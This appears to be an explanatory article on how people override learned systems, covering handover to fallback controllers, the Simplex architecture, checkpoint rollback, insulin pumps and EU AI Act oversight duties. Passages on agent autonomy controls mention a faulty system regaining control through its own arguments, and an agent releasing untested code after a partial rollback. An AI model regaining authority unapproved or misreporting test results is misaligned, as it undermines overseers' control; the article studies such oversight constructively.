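# Overriding Learned Systems: Rollback, Data Correction and Coarser Data Without Wider Failure

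## Learned systems and the ways to override them

A learned system is a machine or program whose behaviour comes partly from data rather than entirely from written rules. Examples include a thermostat that learns a household's routine, a program that forecasts electricity demand, a model that reads medical scans and a chatbot that remembers earlier conversations. Such systems make or carry out some decisions without a person approving each one. An override is any act by which a user removes or limits a system's authority to decide or act. The user may be anyone who depends on the system or runs it, from a householder to a control-room engineer.

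When an ordinary machine such as a conveyor belt fails, stopping it and replacing the broken part usually fixes the problem. A learned system is harder to correct because its behaviour depends partly on what it has retained from data. In *The Risks of Machine Learning Systems*, Tan, Taeihagh and Baxter (2022) treat the difficulty of controlling such a system as a distinct risk. They argue that a manual override works only if the connection to the system is fast enough, the supervisor can tell when to step in, and it is easy to switch from watching to acting. They list separately the risk that a system acquires new and unwanted behaviour after its release. Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which learned from its exchanges on Twitter, picked up racist remarks and conspiracy theories within 24 hours. A person can quickly regain control of a system like that without removing the behaviour it has acquired.

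### Where learned behaviour stays

A system's learned state is everything it has kept from data. In most systems the largest part is the parameters, the numbers inside a model that training adjusts. Thresholds are simpler. For example, a bank's program may block any payment whose fraud score exceeds a value, which may have been set from past cases. A user profile summarizes one person's habits, and a stored memory is a note that an assistant writes and looks up later. The learned state is separate from the training records, which are the readings, clicks and corrections from which the system learns again.

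How easily a user can inspect and change what a system has learned depends on how it is stored. *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (2025), a survey of programs that use language models to carry out tasks, distinguishes three forms of memory. Discrete units, such as pieces of text, stay visible from outside, while the other two forms are held in the model's parameters and in its internal hidden states. Text is the easiest to change. In an example from *MAPLE* (2026), a design for personal assistants, a user called Sarah can read the note that she "prefers code examples over prose explanations" and correct or delete it. If further training had put the same preference into the parameters, she would have no note to delete. *Learning to Remember* (2026) similarly contrasts external stores, which people can inspect and update, with memory inside the model, which is harder to inspect and edit.

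Turning learning off usually doesn't remove what a system has already learned. According to *Disable learning for the temperature schedule*, a Google help page for Nest thermostats, a user who turns learning off stops the thermostat from learning from later adjustments, but the learned schedule stays in force. Clearing that schedule is a separate, optional step. If the user skips it and later turns learning back on, the thermostat starts again from the temperatures in the old schedule. Functions that respond to whether anyone is at home have their own setting and keep changing the temperature until someone disables them too.

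Chatbot memory adds another problem, because the same fact can be stored in several places. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* explains that turning memory off does not delete past chats, and that ChatGPT may form new memories from them if the user turns it on again. Deleting a chat does not necessarily delete a memory saved from it, and deleting the memory does not delete the chat. The option "Don't mention this again" makes ChatGPT refer to something less often but does not delete the source. To remove a fact completely, the user has to delete both the saved memory and the chat it came from, then check the memory summary, archived chats, files and connected apps for other copies. Google and OpenAI are describing their own products, so their accounts show what each control is meant to do, not how reliably it works.

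Stored training records can keep a habit going even while people are training it away. In *Who Taught the Robot That?*, Pathak and Krishna (2026) simulated a robot that carries an object through one of two gaps in a wall and learns from several scripted users, who take over when it does something they dislike. One user taught it to put the object in the wrong place and to prefer a particular gap, then left. The remaining users all preferred the other gap and kept correcting the robot. After eight more rounds, 15% of the departed user's influence on the choice of gap remained. A quarter of every training batch came from stored corrections, which still included the departed user's. When the researchers deleted that user's corrections and changed nothing else, the remaining influence fell to 2%. The simulation was small, with ten runs, and the effect depended on the remaining users agreeing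 about the gap. When they disagreed, the habit faded fully with or without the deletion.

Overriding a single decision has an even narrower effect. Rejecting one recommendation or stopping one payment changes that output but not the parameters behind it, so the system will produce the same output in the next similar case. Some systems also record the override as new data. A Nest thermostat with learning switched on uses a turn of the dial to learn the household's preferences, though the person may only have wanted the room cooler that evening.

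### A heating controller with a faulty sensor

The following case is invented. A home heating controller reads the room temperature every 5 minutes. Each night it uses its records of these readings and the occupants' adjustments to relearn how much heat the house needs and when. It also saves a nightly checkpoint, which is a copy of its learned state at that time.

From the morning of day 10, the sensor reads 2 °C too low. When the occupants set the target to 20 °C, the controller heats the room to 22 °C, because the sensor then reads 20 °C. The controller also learns that holding 20 °C takes more heat than it really does. On six of the following evenings, the occupants turn the target down to 18 °C. From day 15 they also keep new working hours, for reasons unrelated to the sensor. They notice the fault at the end of day 24, before the controller has saved that night's checkpoint.

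Replacing the sensor corrects later readings but does not remove what the controller has learned or the false readings in its records.

### Stuck and in error

A system is stuck when it cannot proceed, or when it keeps a behaviour that no longer fits. A delivery robot facing a locked door is stuck in the first sense. The heating controller is stuck in the second sense on day 15, because it keeps heating for the old working hours at least until its nightly learning catches up. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) gives further examples from software agents. An agent may learn a procedure from one success and repeat it where it does not suit the situation, or rely on a summary written months ago because its search ranks the summary above fresh evidence.

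A system is in error when it acts on false data or a bad model. It can still run smoothly, with nothing appearing blocked. Tan and colleagues cite a real-estate company whose automated system bought more than 6,000 houses after its forecasting model had begun to misjudge prices during the COVID-19 pandemic, at a loss of over $420 million. A competitor that kept people supervising its purchases was relatively unharmed, though two companies are too few to show that supervision made the difference.

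*Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (Sadeghian, Shafaei and colleagues, 2026) defines real drift as a change in P(Y | X), the probability that each answer Y is right given the model's inputs X. For the heating controller, this means the same hour on the same weekday now requires a different temperature. Corruption is an upstream fault that alters the X the model observes but not the relation it should learn. A model should adapt to drift, but adapting to corruption is, in the paper's words, "an error rather than a repair".

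Both can raise a model's error rate, so a monitor that watches only that rate may confuse them. Nobody can compute the error rate until the right answers are known, whereas a check on the inputs alone can run at once. In the invented household, a second thermometer would have exposed the faulty sensor on day 10 but could not have revealed the new working hours.

Confusing the two does damage. A user who mistakes an error for stuckness and pushes the system to learn faster will fix the false data more firmly in it, while one who mistakes a real change for a fault and goes back to an older model will restore habits that people have given up. The controller on day 24 has both problems, so no single button will fix it. Having more buttons doesn't guarantee a better result either. Sadeghian and colleagues tested a policy that could retrain, alert a person or roll back against six alternatives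 on 13 streams of data. On the stream they had chosen to represent corruption, the policy rolled back but still scored below policies that only retrained.

### The possible overrides

Users can hand over control, roll the model back, undo actions, correct the data or make the data coarser. Handing over control lets a person or a fallback mode make the decisions. A fallback mode is a simpler way of running that takes over when the learned part stops running. The aim is to reach a safe state, in which the system can stay without causing harm. Switching the system off is not always safe, because pipes can burst if the heating shuts down in a hard frost.

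Rollback replaces the current learned state with an earlier checkpoint. Undoing an action means reversing it exactly or, if that is impossible, using compensation, a new action that makes up for it, such as a refund. Correction replaces false data with true data, but the parameters learned from the false data remain, so it often needs a second step. That step may be replay or unlearning. Replay reruns the learning from a checkpoint on the corrected data. Unlearning removes the influence of chosen data from a trained model without retraining it from scratch. Coarsening replaces data with a less detailed version, such as hourly averages, or a district instead of an address.

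| Override | What it changes | What it leaves alone | Who can usually do it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handing over control | Who or what decides from now on | Learned state, training records, past actions | End user of a home device or car; operator of a plant or service |
| Rollback | The present learned state, including anything sound learned since the checkpoint | Past actions, false records, the faulty sensor | Operator or provider; seldom the end user |
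| Undoing actions | Effects in the world, so far as anyone can reverse or offset them | The learned state and data that led to the action | End user for small things such as a calendar entry; operator for payments and orders |
| Correction | Records, profiles or stored memories | Parameters already learned from the false data, copies elsewhere, past actions | End user for visible profiles and memories; operator for logs; provider for training data |
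| Coarsening | The detail of the data that the system receives or keeps | Parameters learned from finer data, and any error that all the readings share | End user where a setting allows it; otherwise operator or provider |

The end user lives or works with the system's output, the operator runs the system day to day, and the provider builds and supplies it. In a home, one person may be both end user and operator.

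How much an end user can override depends on which controls the provider offers. According to Google's *Use Smart Schedule on your Nest Learning Thermostat (4th gen)*, a householder with the newest Nest thermostat can let it change the schedule automatically, have it ask first, or stop it from making changes. The householder can also erase all the learned temperature preferences, but cannot roll back this reset. In ChatGPT, an individual can edit or delete saved memories where the controls are available, while in a company's workspace the owners and administrators manage which memory settings members have.

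People outside the provider may also need a way to start a repair they cannot carry out themselves. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) proposes letting users, operators and auditors challenge what a system has stored. A challenge would freeze or limit use of the disputed item while someone examined it, and the user would see a record of the outcome.

Of the five, rollback is the easiest to overestimate. It can restore a digital state, but *MMLA* (2026), a design for models that adapt as they run, points out that it cannot automatically take back a disclosure, a transaction or a decision that a person has already made on the system's advice. The older model may also fail on cases that the newer one handled correctly, which are called negative flips. In *Foundational Design Principles and Patterns for Building Robust and Adaptive GenAI-Native Systems*, Vandeputte (2025) proposes extending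 rollback beyond the model to newly acquired actions, interfaces and ways of representing data, but does not test this experimentally. Practice seems to lag well behind the proposal. Ding and colleagues coded 435 works on agents with lasting memory and related subjects, and found that rollback was the rarest operation on stored state.

### Cascades

Few learned systems work alone. A downstream system is any model, program or organisation that uses another system's output. Suppose a hospital's triage model sends risk scores to a program that assigns beds. If staff switch off the triage model for good reason, the bed program may receive blanks or keep using yesterday's scores as though they were new. A cascade is a failure that spreads this way, from the overridden system to the systems connected to it. It can happen even when the override is correct and the original fault doesn't spread, because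 the harm can come from how the connected systems respond to the override.

Replacing a model, like removing one, can disrupt whatever depends on it. Vandeputte expects that swapping the model beneath a service will change the service's behaviour, with ripple effects on its dependents, because the new model is unlikely to behave exactly like the old. Rollback also swaps the model, so programs that have adjusted to the newer one may fail when the older one returns. A fault can also return through connections between systems after it has been removed. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* therefore includes in recovery a check on whether the fault can still reactivate through copies, summaries or synchronisation with other stores. For example, a user who deletes a false entry in one place may find that the next synchronisation restores it.

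## Handing control to a simpler system or a person

Handing control to a simpler system or a person is usually the quickest override, because nobody has to find the fault in the learned system first. It doesn't fix the fault, but it gives people time to make slower repairs, provided that the replacement can operate safely and takes over soon enough.

### The steps of a handover

A handover starts when a person presses a button, a monitor finds a reading or command outside its limits, or data stop arriving. In their safety-argument templates for autonomous systems, Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) divide such a monitor into guards for the environment, the system's health and its behaviour. On a delivery robot, these might respond to ice on the pavement, a failed camera and a swerve towards the kerb. Plausible errors can still get past them. For example, the faulty sensor in the invented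 household reads 20 °C when the room is at 22 °C, and a simple limit check would accept that reading.

Only one system or person should control the equipment at a time. If an occupant turns the heater down while the learned controller can still send commands, the controller may turn it up again five minutes later. Switching to the fallback has to cut the controller's access to the heater and cancel any commands it has already queued, such as a warm-up at 5 a.m. Other features that can change the heating are easy to miss, such as the Nest functions that respond to whether anyone is at home. The user also has to decide whether the system should keep learning during the fallback. If it does, it may treat the fallback's crude schedule as the household's new preference.

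The fallback mode normally gives up some comfort, speed or economy for predictable behaviour. It should also show clearly that it is active, because an occupant who thinks the learned controller is still running will misread what the heater does.

Returning control to the learned system requires its own conditions. If the fallback took over at 23 °C and gave way at 22.9 °C, control could switch back and forth all evening, so engineers usually set the return limit well inside the handover limit. A normal room temperature is also not enough to justify the return, because the learned controller still overestimates how much heat the house needs, even with a new sensor. One way to detect this is to run the learned system in shadow, where it produces commands that are not carried out. *Making Agents More Consistent* (Weber and Taneja, 2026) includes such a stage in a design for software agents,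 in which the new and the existing procedure both run but only the existing one takes effect. In the house, a few days in shadow would show the learned controller commanding more power than the room needs.

### From reduced authority to a full stop

A user can often give a system less authority without replacing it. In *An Adjustable Autonomy Agent for Intelligent Environments*, Ball, Callaghan and Gardner (2010) imagined a home with separate sliders, like those on a mixing desk, to set how much the software may do on its own for heating, lighting and security. They also described a NASA rover whose users could take over one subsystem while the others kept running autonomously.

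In their design, each rule the software learns has a confidence level that rises as the software detects a person repeating an action. The rule takes effect only above a threshold. The user can cap the confidence the software may assign by itself. With a cap of 75%, the remaining 25% has to come from the user, so the software must ask before it acts on the rule. The prototype ran in a miniature room and controlled only the lights. At its most autonomous setting, it had to detect the same action six times before it could adopt a rule by itself. The trials tested whether the cap worked as a mechanism but did not establish whether householders would set it sensibly.

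The steps below reduced authority are automatic fallback, manual control and a stop, in that order. Each step relies less on the learned part than the one before it, but depends on something else.

| Level | Who or what decides | In the heated house | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reduced authority | The learned controller, within limits or after approval | It proposes schedules and may not exceed 60% power | A sound limit, and someone to approve |
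| Automatic fallback | A simpler controller | A plain thermostat follows a fixed schedule | A working sensor |
| Manual control | A person | An occupant sets the heater's power by hand | Someone present, awake and informed |
| Stop | Nobody | The heater stays off | Weather in which an unheated house comes to no harm |

Stopping a system can be dangerous because it ends the system's useful work along with its errors. An aircraft in flight cannot stop, a car that halts in a motorway lane becomes an obstacle, and a patient on a ventilator needs the next breath. The safe state for such systems is a reduced form of activity, such as level flight, a slow drive to the hard shoulder or a fixed breathing rate.

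Whether an action is safe can also depend on when it is taken. Switching off the heater does no harm in May but may burst the pipes in January. A usable definition of a safe state therefore has to include the conditions and the time limit. For the invented house, it might be "hold at least 8 °C, on a thermostat with its own sensor, for up to two weeks, and alert the owner at once."

### The Simplex architecture

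The best-known design for an automatic handover is Simplex, which Lui Sha set out in his 2001 paper "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity". Crenshaw's 2008 dissertation describes it as a way to combine two algorithms so that the system keeps the safety of one and gains the features of the other. A complex, high-performance controller normally runs the machine, with a simple controller, whose behaviour engineers have verified, as a backup. A decision module checks the complex controller's output and switches to the simple one when necessary. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) applies the design to controllers trained by reinforcement learning, which adapt well but are hard to verify.

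Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, explained the idea with a sorting program. Suppose a team has proved that a slow sorting program is correct but cannot prove the same for a fast one. A verified layer lets the fast program rearrange the items but not alter, add or delete any. The system then checks whether the output is in order, which takes far less work than sorting. If the output is out of order, or the fast program has not finished when a timer expires, the slow program sorts the items instead. The result is therefore correct whatever the fast program contains.

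Physical control is harder because often nobody can tell at the time whether a steering or heating command is correct. The decision module can still estimate what state the command would put the machine in. In Sha's version, it rejects any command that might lead to instability and accepts all others, even though some may be incorrect.

Simplex therefore protects against dangerous commands, but not poor ones. A guard set to protect the hypothetical house from frost and fire would never react to a living room at 22 °C, so the learned controller could waste fuel and annoy the occupants for months without leaving the safe range. Users still need a way to take over for reasons that the decision module does not cover.

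Sha gives the Boeing 777 as a practical example. Its normal flight controller uses sophisticated software written for that aircraft, while its secondary controller uses control laws from the Boeing 747, which had by then been in use for more than 25 years. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within the range of conditions that the secondary controller can stabilise. This requirement restricts the normal controller even on flights when nothing goes wrong.

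#### Switching while recovery is still possible

The simple controller can guarantee safety only from certain starting points. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) calls a state admissible if it satisfies every safety constraint and operating limit, and recoverable if the simple controller can keep the system in recoverable states from then on. Some admissible states are not recoverable. For example, a car travelling at full speed one metre from a wall has not yet crashed, but no controller can prevent the crash.

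A braking rover, an example from *Neural Simplex Architecture* (2019), makes the boundary exact. The simple controller does nothing but brake as hard as it can. From speed v, with maximum deceleration a, the rover needs this distance to stop:

braking distance = v² / (2a)

The state is recoverable if the nearest obstacle is farther away than the rover's stopping distance. A rover that can brake at 2 m/s² needs 4² / (2 × 2) = 4 metres to stop from 4 m/s. Doubling its speed to 8 m/s quadruples that distance to 16 metres.

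Switching at exactly 4 metres would be too late, because the decision module checks only at intervals. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* describes the common remedy of shrinking the recoverable region by the most that the state could change in one interval. Suppose the module checks every half second and the learned controller could accelerate at 2 m/s² between checks. The rover could travel 2.25 metres and reach 5 m/s before the next check, and would then need 6.25 metres to stop. The module should therefore hand over to the brakes whenever a stationary obstacle is within 8.5 metres, more than twice the 4 metres needed for braking alone.

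The guarantee requires this margin, but a large margin causes many handovers that turn out to be unnecessary. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) notes that some designs use several layers of fallback instead of one to make the system less cautious. For example, a rover might slow down at 12 metres and brake fully at 8.5.

The guarantee also depends on conditions that can easily fail in practice. According to *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017), it holds only if the simple controller and the decision module both run in every control cycle. If they share an operating system with the complex controller, an operating system crash makes all three fail. Sha proposed putting the simple part on its own chip for this reason. Adhikary and Dey (2026) write in *Safe Controller Synthesis Using Lyapunov-based Barriers for Linear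 Hybrid Systems* that existing methods for designing backup controllers set no deadline for bringing a system back on course. Physical damage can also break the guarantee. If wear reduces the rover's braking to 1 m/s², stopping from 4 m/s takes 8 metres, and a decision module that still assumes 2 m/s² will switch too late.

Most of these designs focus on switching to a safe fallback. *Neural Simplex Architecture* presents the reverse switch, back to the learned controller, as a new feature. For a learned system, switching back is harder than switching to the fallback, because the rover may be safely stopped while the model that drove it at the wall remains unchanged.

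### Starting the fallback without a jump

Even a well-timed handover can jolt the machine, because the two controllers may issue very different commands in the same situation. *Dynamic-Weighted Simplex Strategy for Learning Enabled Cyber Physical Systems* (2019) names sudden transitions as one of the main difficulties with Simplex. Control engineers call a handover without such a jolt a "bumpless transfer".

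Return to the heated house. The learned controller is running the heater at 50% power. The target is 20 °C, the true temperature is 22 °C, and the fallback has its own accurate thermometer. The fallback is a proportional-integral controller, the standard type in industry, and its output has two parts. The proportional part responds to the present gap between target and measured temperature. The stored integral builds up from past gaps and supplies the steady power that the house needs even when the gap is zero. With a gain of 10 percentage points per °C:

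power = 10 × (target − measured temperature) + stored integral

A fallback that has just started has no history, so its stored integral is zero. It calculates 10 × (20 − 22) + 0 = −20. A heater cannot deliver negative power, so the output drops from 50% to 0% at once.

To avoid the drop, the engineer calculates the stored integral from the present output. The proportional part is −20, so the integral must be 70 for the sum to be 50. The fallback then starts at exactly 50% and changes gradually. If its integral changes by 10 points per hour for each degree of gap, and the room stays at 22 °C, power would fall by 20 points in the first hour.

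The preset is a mistake in this house, even though it works as intended. The learned controller's 50% output has been overheating the room, and the preset makes the fallback start at the same output. The room then stays too warm until the integral runs down. The sudden drop to 0% would have been better for the occupants, since a warm room can cool for an hour without harm.

The right preset for the integral therefore depends on the reason for the handover. If the learned controller has crashed but its last command was sensible, copying that command avoids an unnecessary jump in output. If the last command is suspect, the fallback should start from an older output. Suppose the house needed 40% to hold 20 °C in similar weather before the sensor failed on day 10. Setting the integral to 60 would start the fallback at 40%. In a boiler or an aircraft, where a step of that size might do damage,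 the engineer could also limit how fast the output changes.

*Dynamic-Weighted Simplex Strategy* offers a different remedy, which is to output a weighted sum of the two controllers' commands. Ordinary Simplex switches the weights abruptly from 1 and 0 to 0 and 1, whereas this method can also use values in between. With equal weights, the heater would run at 25%, halfway between the commands of 50% and 0%. Blending makes the change less abrupt, but a possibly faulty command continues to affect the output until the blending ends.

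A shared sensor does more lasting damage than a bad preset. If the household's faulty sensor shows the target of 20 °C when the room is at 22 °C, a fallback controller that reads it finds no gap to correct. A bumpless preset sets the integral to 50, and the heater stays at 50% because a gap of zero leaves the integral unchanged. Starting the integral from zero only delays the same result. The room cools until the sensor reads below 20 °C, and the controller adds power until the reading returns to 20 °C, when the true temperature is again 22 °C. An independent thermometer would help the household more than a better fallback algorithm.

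### When an insulin pump loses its sensor

The same choices arise in automated insulin delivery devices, which people wear day and night. People with type 1 diabetes make little or no insulin. A sensor under the skin measures glucose every few minutes, a program calculates the dose, and a pump delivers it. Neither a full dose nor a full stop is a safe state, because too much insulin can cause dangerously low blood glucose, and several hours without any can lead to ketoacidosis, a life-threatening build-up of acids in the blood.

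When sensor readings stop arriving, the program can no longer adjust the dose to the wearer's glucose. Commercial systems tolerate a short gap and then move to a steady background rate, known as the basal rate. The Omnipod 5, a tubeless pump made by Insulet, has an intermediate mode for this, which delivers either the basal rate it has learned from the wearer's past insulin use or the rate the wearer has programmed for manual mode, whichever is lower. If the learned rate were 1.1 units an hour and the programmed rate 0.8, the wearer would get 0.8. This guards against an overdose while the pump has no glucose readings, but glucose may drift upwards.

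In full manual mode, the pump delivers the programmed rate instead of the learned one, and the wearer decides everything else, including meal and correction doses. This protects the wearer from a bad learned value, but it relies on settings that someone may have entered months earlier and not checked since. The better the automatic mode works, the less reason anyone has to keep the manual settings up to date. A teenager who has grown 10 cm since the last clinic visit may fall back to a rate meant for a smaller body.

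Losing the sensor is also the easier fault to handle, because the pump can detect missing data. If the sensor instead keeps sending wrong values, like the sensor in the heated house, the pump has no gap to detect. The wearer can catch the error with a finger-prick test, which measures glucose in a drop of blood independently of the sensor.

Falling back to manual mode can harm the user's health. Clinical trials have generally found that automated insulin delivery keeps glucose in the target range for more of the day than a pump without it. Those trials compare treatments over weeks or months, so they do not measure the harm from one evening in manual mode, but they suggest that someone who stays in it for weeks after a brief sensor fault will probably be worse off.

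Manual control needs limits as well. Sha's medical example is a pump that lets a patient press a button for more painkiller after surgery. Too much of the drug can kill, and nobody can verify the patient the way engineers verify a controller, so the pump has to keep the system safe whatever the patient does. An insulin pump's maximum dose provides the same protection and should stay in force when the automation turns off.

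### Permission to go down and permission to come back

In an emergency, a user who has to wait for approval may miss the chance to recover. Weber and Taneja, of the software company Pheo, therefore propose that an agent's autonomy can be reduced without authorisation, but that a human must authorise every increase and the agent never sets its own level. Their agents turn repeated tasks into fixed scripts and use a language model for everything else. If a script starts to go wrong, a monitor or a person can withdraw it at once, and its tasks return to the language model. Before a script takes on more work, a reviewer has to examine a readable summary of what would change.

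The argument for the rule is that a delay in removing a harmful controller lets the harm continue, while a delay in restoring a good one usually causes only inconvenience. The rule also prevents a faulty system from regaining control through its own arguments or calculations.

Handing control to a simpler system or a person works only if that fallback is sound. Weber and Taneja require a test of the fallback before a new script handles any work. The test confirms that the older procedure can still reach the model, instructions, tools and data it needs, and if it fails, the script is not put into use. Unlike an insulin pump's manual settings, the language model also gets regular use, because it still handles unusual requests every day.

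A needless downgrade also does harm, because someone who withdraws a good script as a precaution gets less consistent answers at a higher price. Weber and Taneja repeated 42 database questions three times each. Three of the four language-model set-ups gave matching answers on only 11 to 13 of the questions, and the fourth on 26. The scripts gave the same output on all 456 repeated runs and used 14% to 56% fewer tokens, the units of text for which model providers charge.

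Leaving a script in place also has risks. The check that assigns requests to scripts wrongly let through 2.6% of naturally reworded requests and 26% of those near the edge of what a script covers, and a script repeats the same mistake every time. These are a company's preliminary results on its own design, but they suggest that handing over control in either direction has risks.

The objection is stronger outside software. A false alarm that stops a car in a tunnel puts people at risk, and many cars stopping at once can overwhelm the remote staff meant to help them. Letting anyone trigger a downgrade without permission also lets pranksters and attackers do it.

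There should be limits on what people can do to a system without permission, but anyone who depends on it should be able to move it at once, without asking, to a tested fallback that can run for some time. A complete stop should be equally easy only where stopping is safe. Elsewhere, a stop button should start a controlled move to a safe state, as when a car pulls onto the hard shoulder before stopping. The person need not justify the downgrade beforehand, but the system should record it, alert whoever is responsible and prompt a review within hours, so that a mistaken downgrade is not left in place through neglect.

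Reviewers who approve the return of control to the learned system can begin to do so without proper scrutiny. Weber and Taneja propose monitoring them for this. If reviewers approve changes within seconds, never open the evidence and reject nothing for three months, the system suspends unattended admission of new scripts for that kind of task.

### Legal duties and technical standards

The European Union's AI Act sets out what people assigned to oversee a system it classes as high-risk must be able to do. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, an online copy of the text as of 27 July 2026, they must be able to decide not to use the system in any particular situation, or to disregard, override or reverse its output (Article 14(4)(d)). They must also be able to intervene in its operation or interrupt it with a "stop" button or a similar procedure that allows the system "to come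 to a ..." (Article 14(4)(e)).

The wording allows for the possibility that switching a system off does not make it safe. However, both abilities apply only "as appropriate and proportionate", and they are given to the people assigned to oversight, who need not include the patient, passenger or tenant whom the system affects. Article 14(4) also covers the system's output and operation but does not mention its learned state, so a provider could supply a good stop button without any way to remove what the system had wrongly learned.

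Article 15(4), reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 15*, covers fallback modes. It requires high-risk systems to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies, including those that arise from their interaction with people or other systems. Providers may meet this requirement through technical redundancy, which "may include backup or fail-safe plans", so a fallback is permitted but not required. The same paragraph requires developers of systems that keep learning in use to eliminate or reduce the risk that biased outputs feed into later inputs. The *Robustness guideline* from AESIA, Spain's supervisory agency for AI, has a section on redundancy and backup plans.

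These duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review reported that an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026. The law firm Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* says the law postpones Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter, including Articles 14 and 15. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, the rules will apply to the uses listed in Annex III, including employment, credit assessment and critical infrastructure, from 2 December 2027. They will apply to AI built into products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices and machinery, from 2 August 2028. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) cites late technical standards and slow preparation by national authorities as reasons for the changes.

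An insulin pump controlled by AI could fall into the group with the 2028 date. The heating controller will probably not be covered at all. Under the Omnibus, a system intended solely for convenience, automation or better performance does not fulfil a safety function, which matters when regulators classify AI inside a product. A householder's power to override a learning thermostat will therefore still depend mainly on what the manufacturer chooses to offer.

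Two voluntary documents from 2024 deal more directly with the handover. ISO/IEC TS 8200 (ISO, 2024), a technical specification on the controllability of automated AI systems, covers the process and cost of transferring control, how to react to uncertainty during the transfer, and how to verify and validate the arrangements. Its contents list also separates the effects of a change of state from the side effects. Unlike Article 14, which concerns whether a person can intervene, the specification treats the intervention as an operation that can itself go wrong.

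IEEE's *Standard for Fail-Safe Design of Autonomous and Semi-Autonomous Systems* (IEEE 7009, 2024) covers the state a system enters after the handover. It includes procedures for measuring, testing and certifying how safely a system fails, on a scale from weak to strong, and instructions for improving the system if the result is unsatisfactory. A similar test of the heated house would involve disconnecting the main sensor on one freezing night, feeding in a false but plausible reading on another, and recording each time whether the fallback took over and how cold the pipes became.

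## Returning to an earlier version of the model

A fallback mode keeps the equipment running, but someone still has to deal with what the system has learned. If an earlier version worked well, a rollback is often the quickest repair because it requires knowing only roughly when the fault began, not understanding it in detail. It also requires a complete checkpoint from before the fault began, and the old version may no longer suit present conditions.

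### What a checkpoint has to contain

Restoring only a model's parameters seldom brings back an earlier version, because the parameters work with other parts that developers update at different times. The table lists the main parts and what can happen if a rollback leaves the newer version of one in place.

| Part | What it does | What can go wrong if the newer version stays |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | Turn inputs into predictions or text | The fault remains, because most of the learning is here |
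| Feature code | Turns raw records into the model's inputs | The old model expects Fahrenheit and receives Celsius, so it treats a room at 20 °C as if it were at −7 °C |
| Thresholds | Decide which scores trigger an action | A bank blocks payments that score above 0.9, but the old model rarely scores even obvious fraud above 0.7, so the bank blocks almost nothing |
| Prompts | Give a language model standing instructions | An instruction meant to restrain a talkative new model makes the old one curt |
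| Search index | Stores documents as lists of numbers, so that a program can find those close in meaning to a question | The old model converts questions into numbers differently, and the search returns irrelevant documents |
| Memory format | Sets the layout of stored notes | The old program misreads notes saved since the update |
| Routing | Sends each request to a particular model | Some requests still reach the withdrawn model |

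Lonkar (2026), in *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents*, adds the versions of any outside tools, the switches that turn functions on for some users, and the steps for converting stored memory back to its old layout. Lonkar recommends testing the whole recovery procedure in advance, and supports the paper's statistical methods with proofs and a simulation, but does not test the recovery procedure on a working agent.

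If a rollback restores only some parts, the result may be a combination that never existed before. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Safe to Resume?*, examined 12 systems that save and restore software agents. Some restore only the agent's record of its conversation and progress, some restore the files it works on, and some restore a whole virtual machine with its running programs. After a rollback, the agent continues from a mixture:

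state after rollback = saved parts from the checkpoint + other parts as they happen to be + the outside world as it is now

Cline, a coding assistant, lets a user restore the files, the task history or both. If the user restores only the files, the history may still record that every test passed, although the tests ran on code that is no longer there. Both the history and the files are genuine, but they no longer match, so the agent may release untested code. Wu and colleagues ran 1,735 trials across five systems and found that such recovery failures were common. Even a snapshot of the whole machine leaves out sent emails and completed payments.

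The simplest protection is to give each release one version number that covers all its parts, and to restore the release as a unit. A model that expects Celsius will make errors if it receives Fahrenheit, but some mismatches are harmless. Monolith, a recommendation system built by ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, ran with one on purpose. It sent new parameters for individual users and items to its live servers at intervals of minutes, but updated the parameters shared by everyone less often (Liu, Zou and colleagues, *Monolith*, 2022). The developers saw no conspicuous loss of quality, because the shared parameters change slowly.

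### How often to save, and how long to keep

ByteDance's Monolith models usually took up several terabytes, and saving one used a lot of memory and disk capacity, so in 2022 the company saved the state of its training servers once a day. A server that failed would lose up to a day of learning, but Liu and colleagues found this tolerable in their experiments.

In an example from the blog Machine Learning at Scale, each of 1,000 servers has a 0.01% chance of failing on a given day, so one fails about every 10 days. With 15 million daily users, each failure loses one day's feedback from about 15,000 people, or one user in a thousand.

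This reasoning applies to a broken server but not to a faulty model. A bad update can affect all 1,000 servers, so going back one day would discard a day's feedback from all 15 million people. Saving the model daily also doesn't help if the last clean copy is gone by the time anyone notices the fault.

This could easily happen in the heated house. Its sensor failed on the morning of day 10, and the occupants noticed at the end of day 24, before that night's save. If the controller keeps the last 14 nightly checkpoints, they date from nights 10 to 23. All of them include learning from false readings, so the household has no clean checkpoint to restore.

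If the controller keeps 30 checkpoints, the checkpoint from night 9 is still available. Restoring it removes the effect of the faulty sensor but also discards 15 days of learning, from day 10 to day 24, including the occupants' real change in working hours on day 15.

Fifteen checkpoints would have been just enough to include night 9. In general, the retention period must exceed the detection delay, which is the time between the start of a fault and its discovery. A safe rule also allows for the gap between saves, because the last clean checkpoint may be almost one full gap older than the fault:

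retention period ≥ longest expected detection delay + time between checkpoints

Nobody knows the detection delay in advance, but the schedule of independent checks gives an upper estimate. If a technician's yearly visit is the only check on the sensor, a fault could go unnoticed for a year, and 30 nights of checkpoints would be far too few.

A long retention period does not require hundreds of copies. Suppose the controller keeps the last seven nights and also every seventh night for several months. At the end of day 24 it would hold nights 17 to 23, plus nights 7 and 14. Restoring night 7 would lose two more days of sound learning than restoring night 9, but these nine copies are more useful to the household than the 14 consecutive ones. Old checkpoints do pose a privacy risk, because they may preserve the influence of data that people have since asked the provider to delete.

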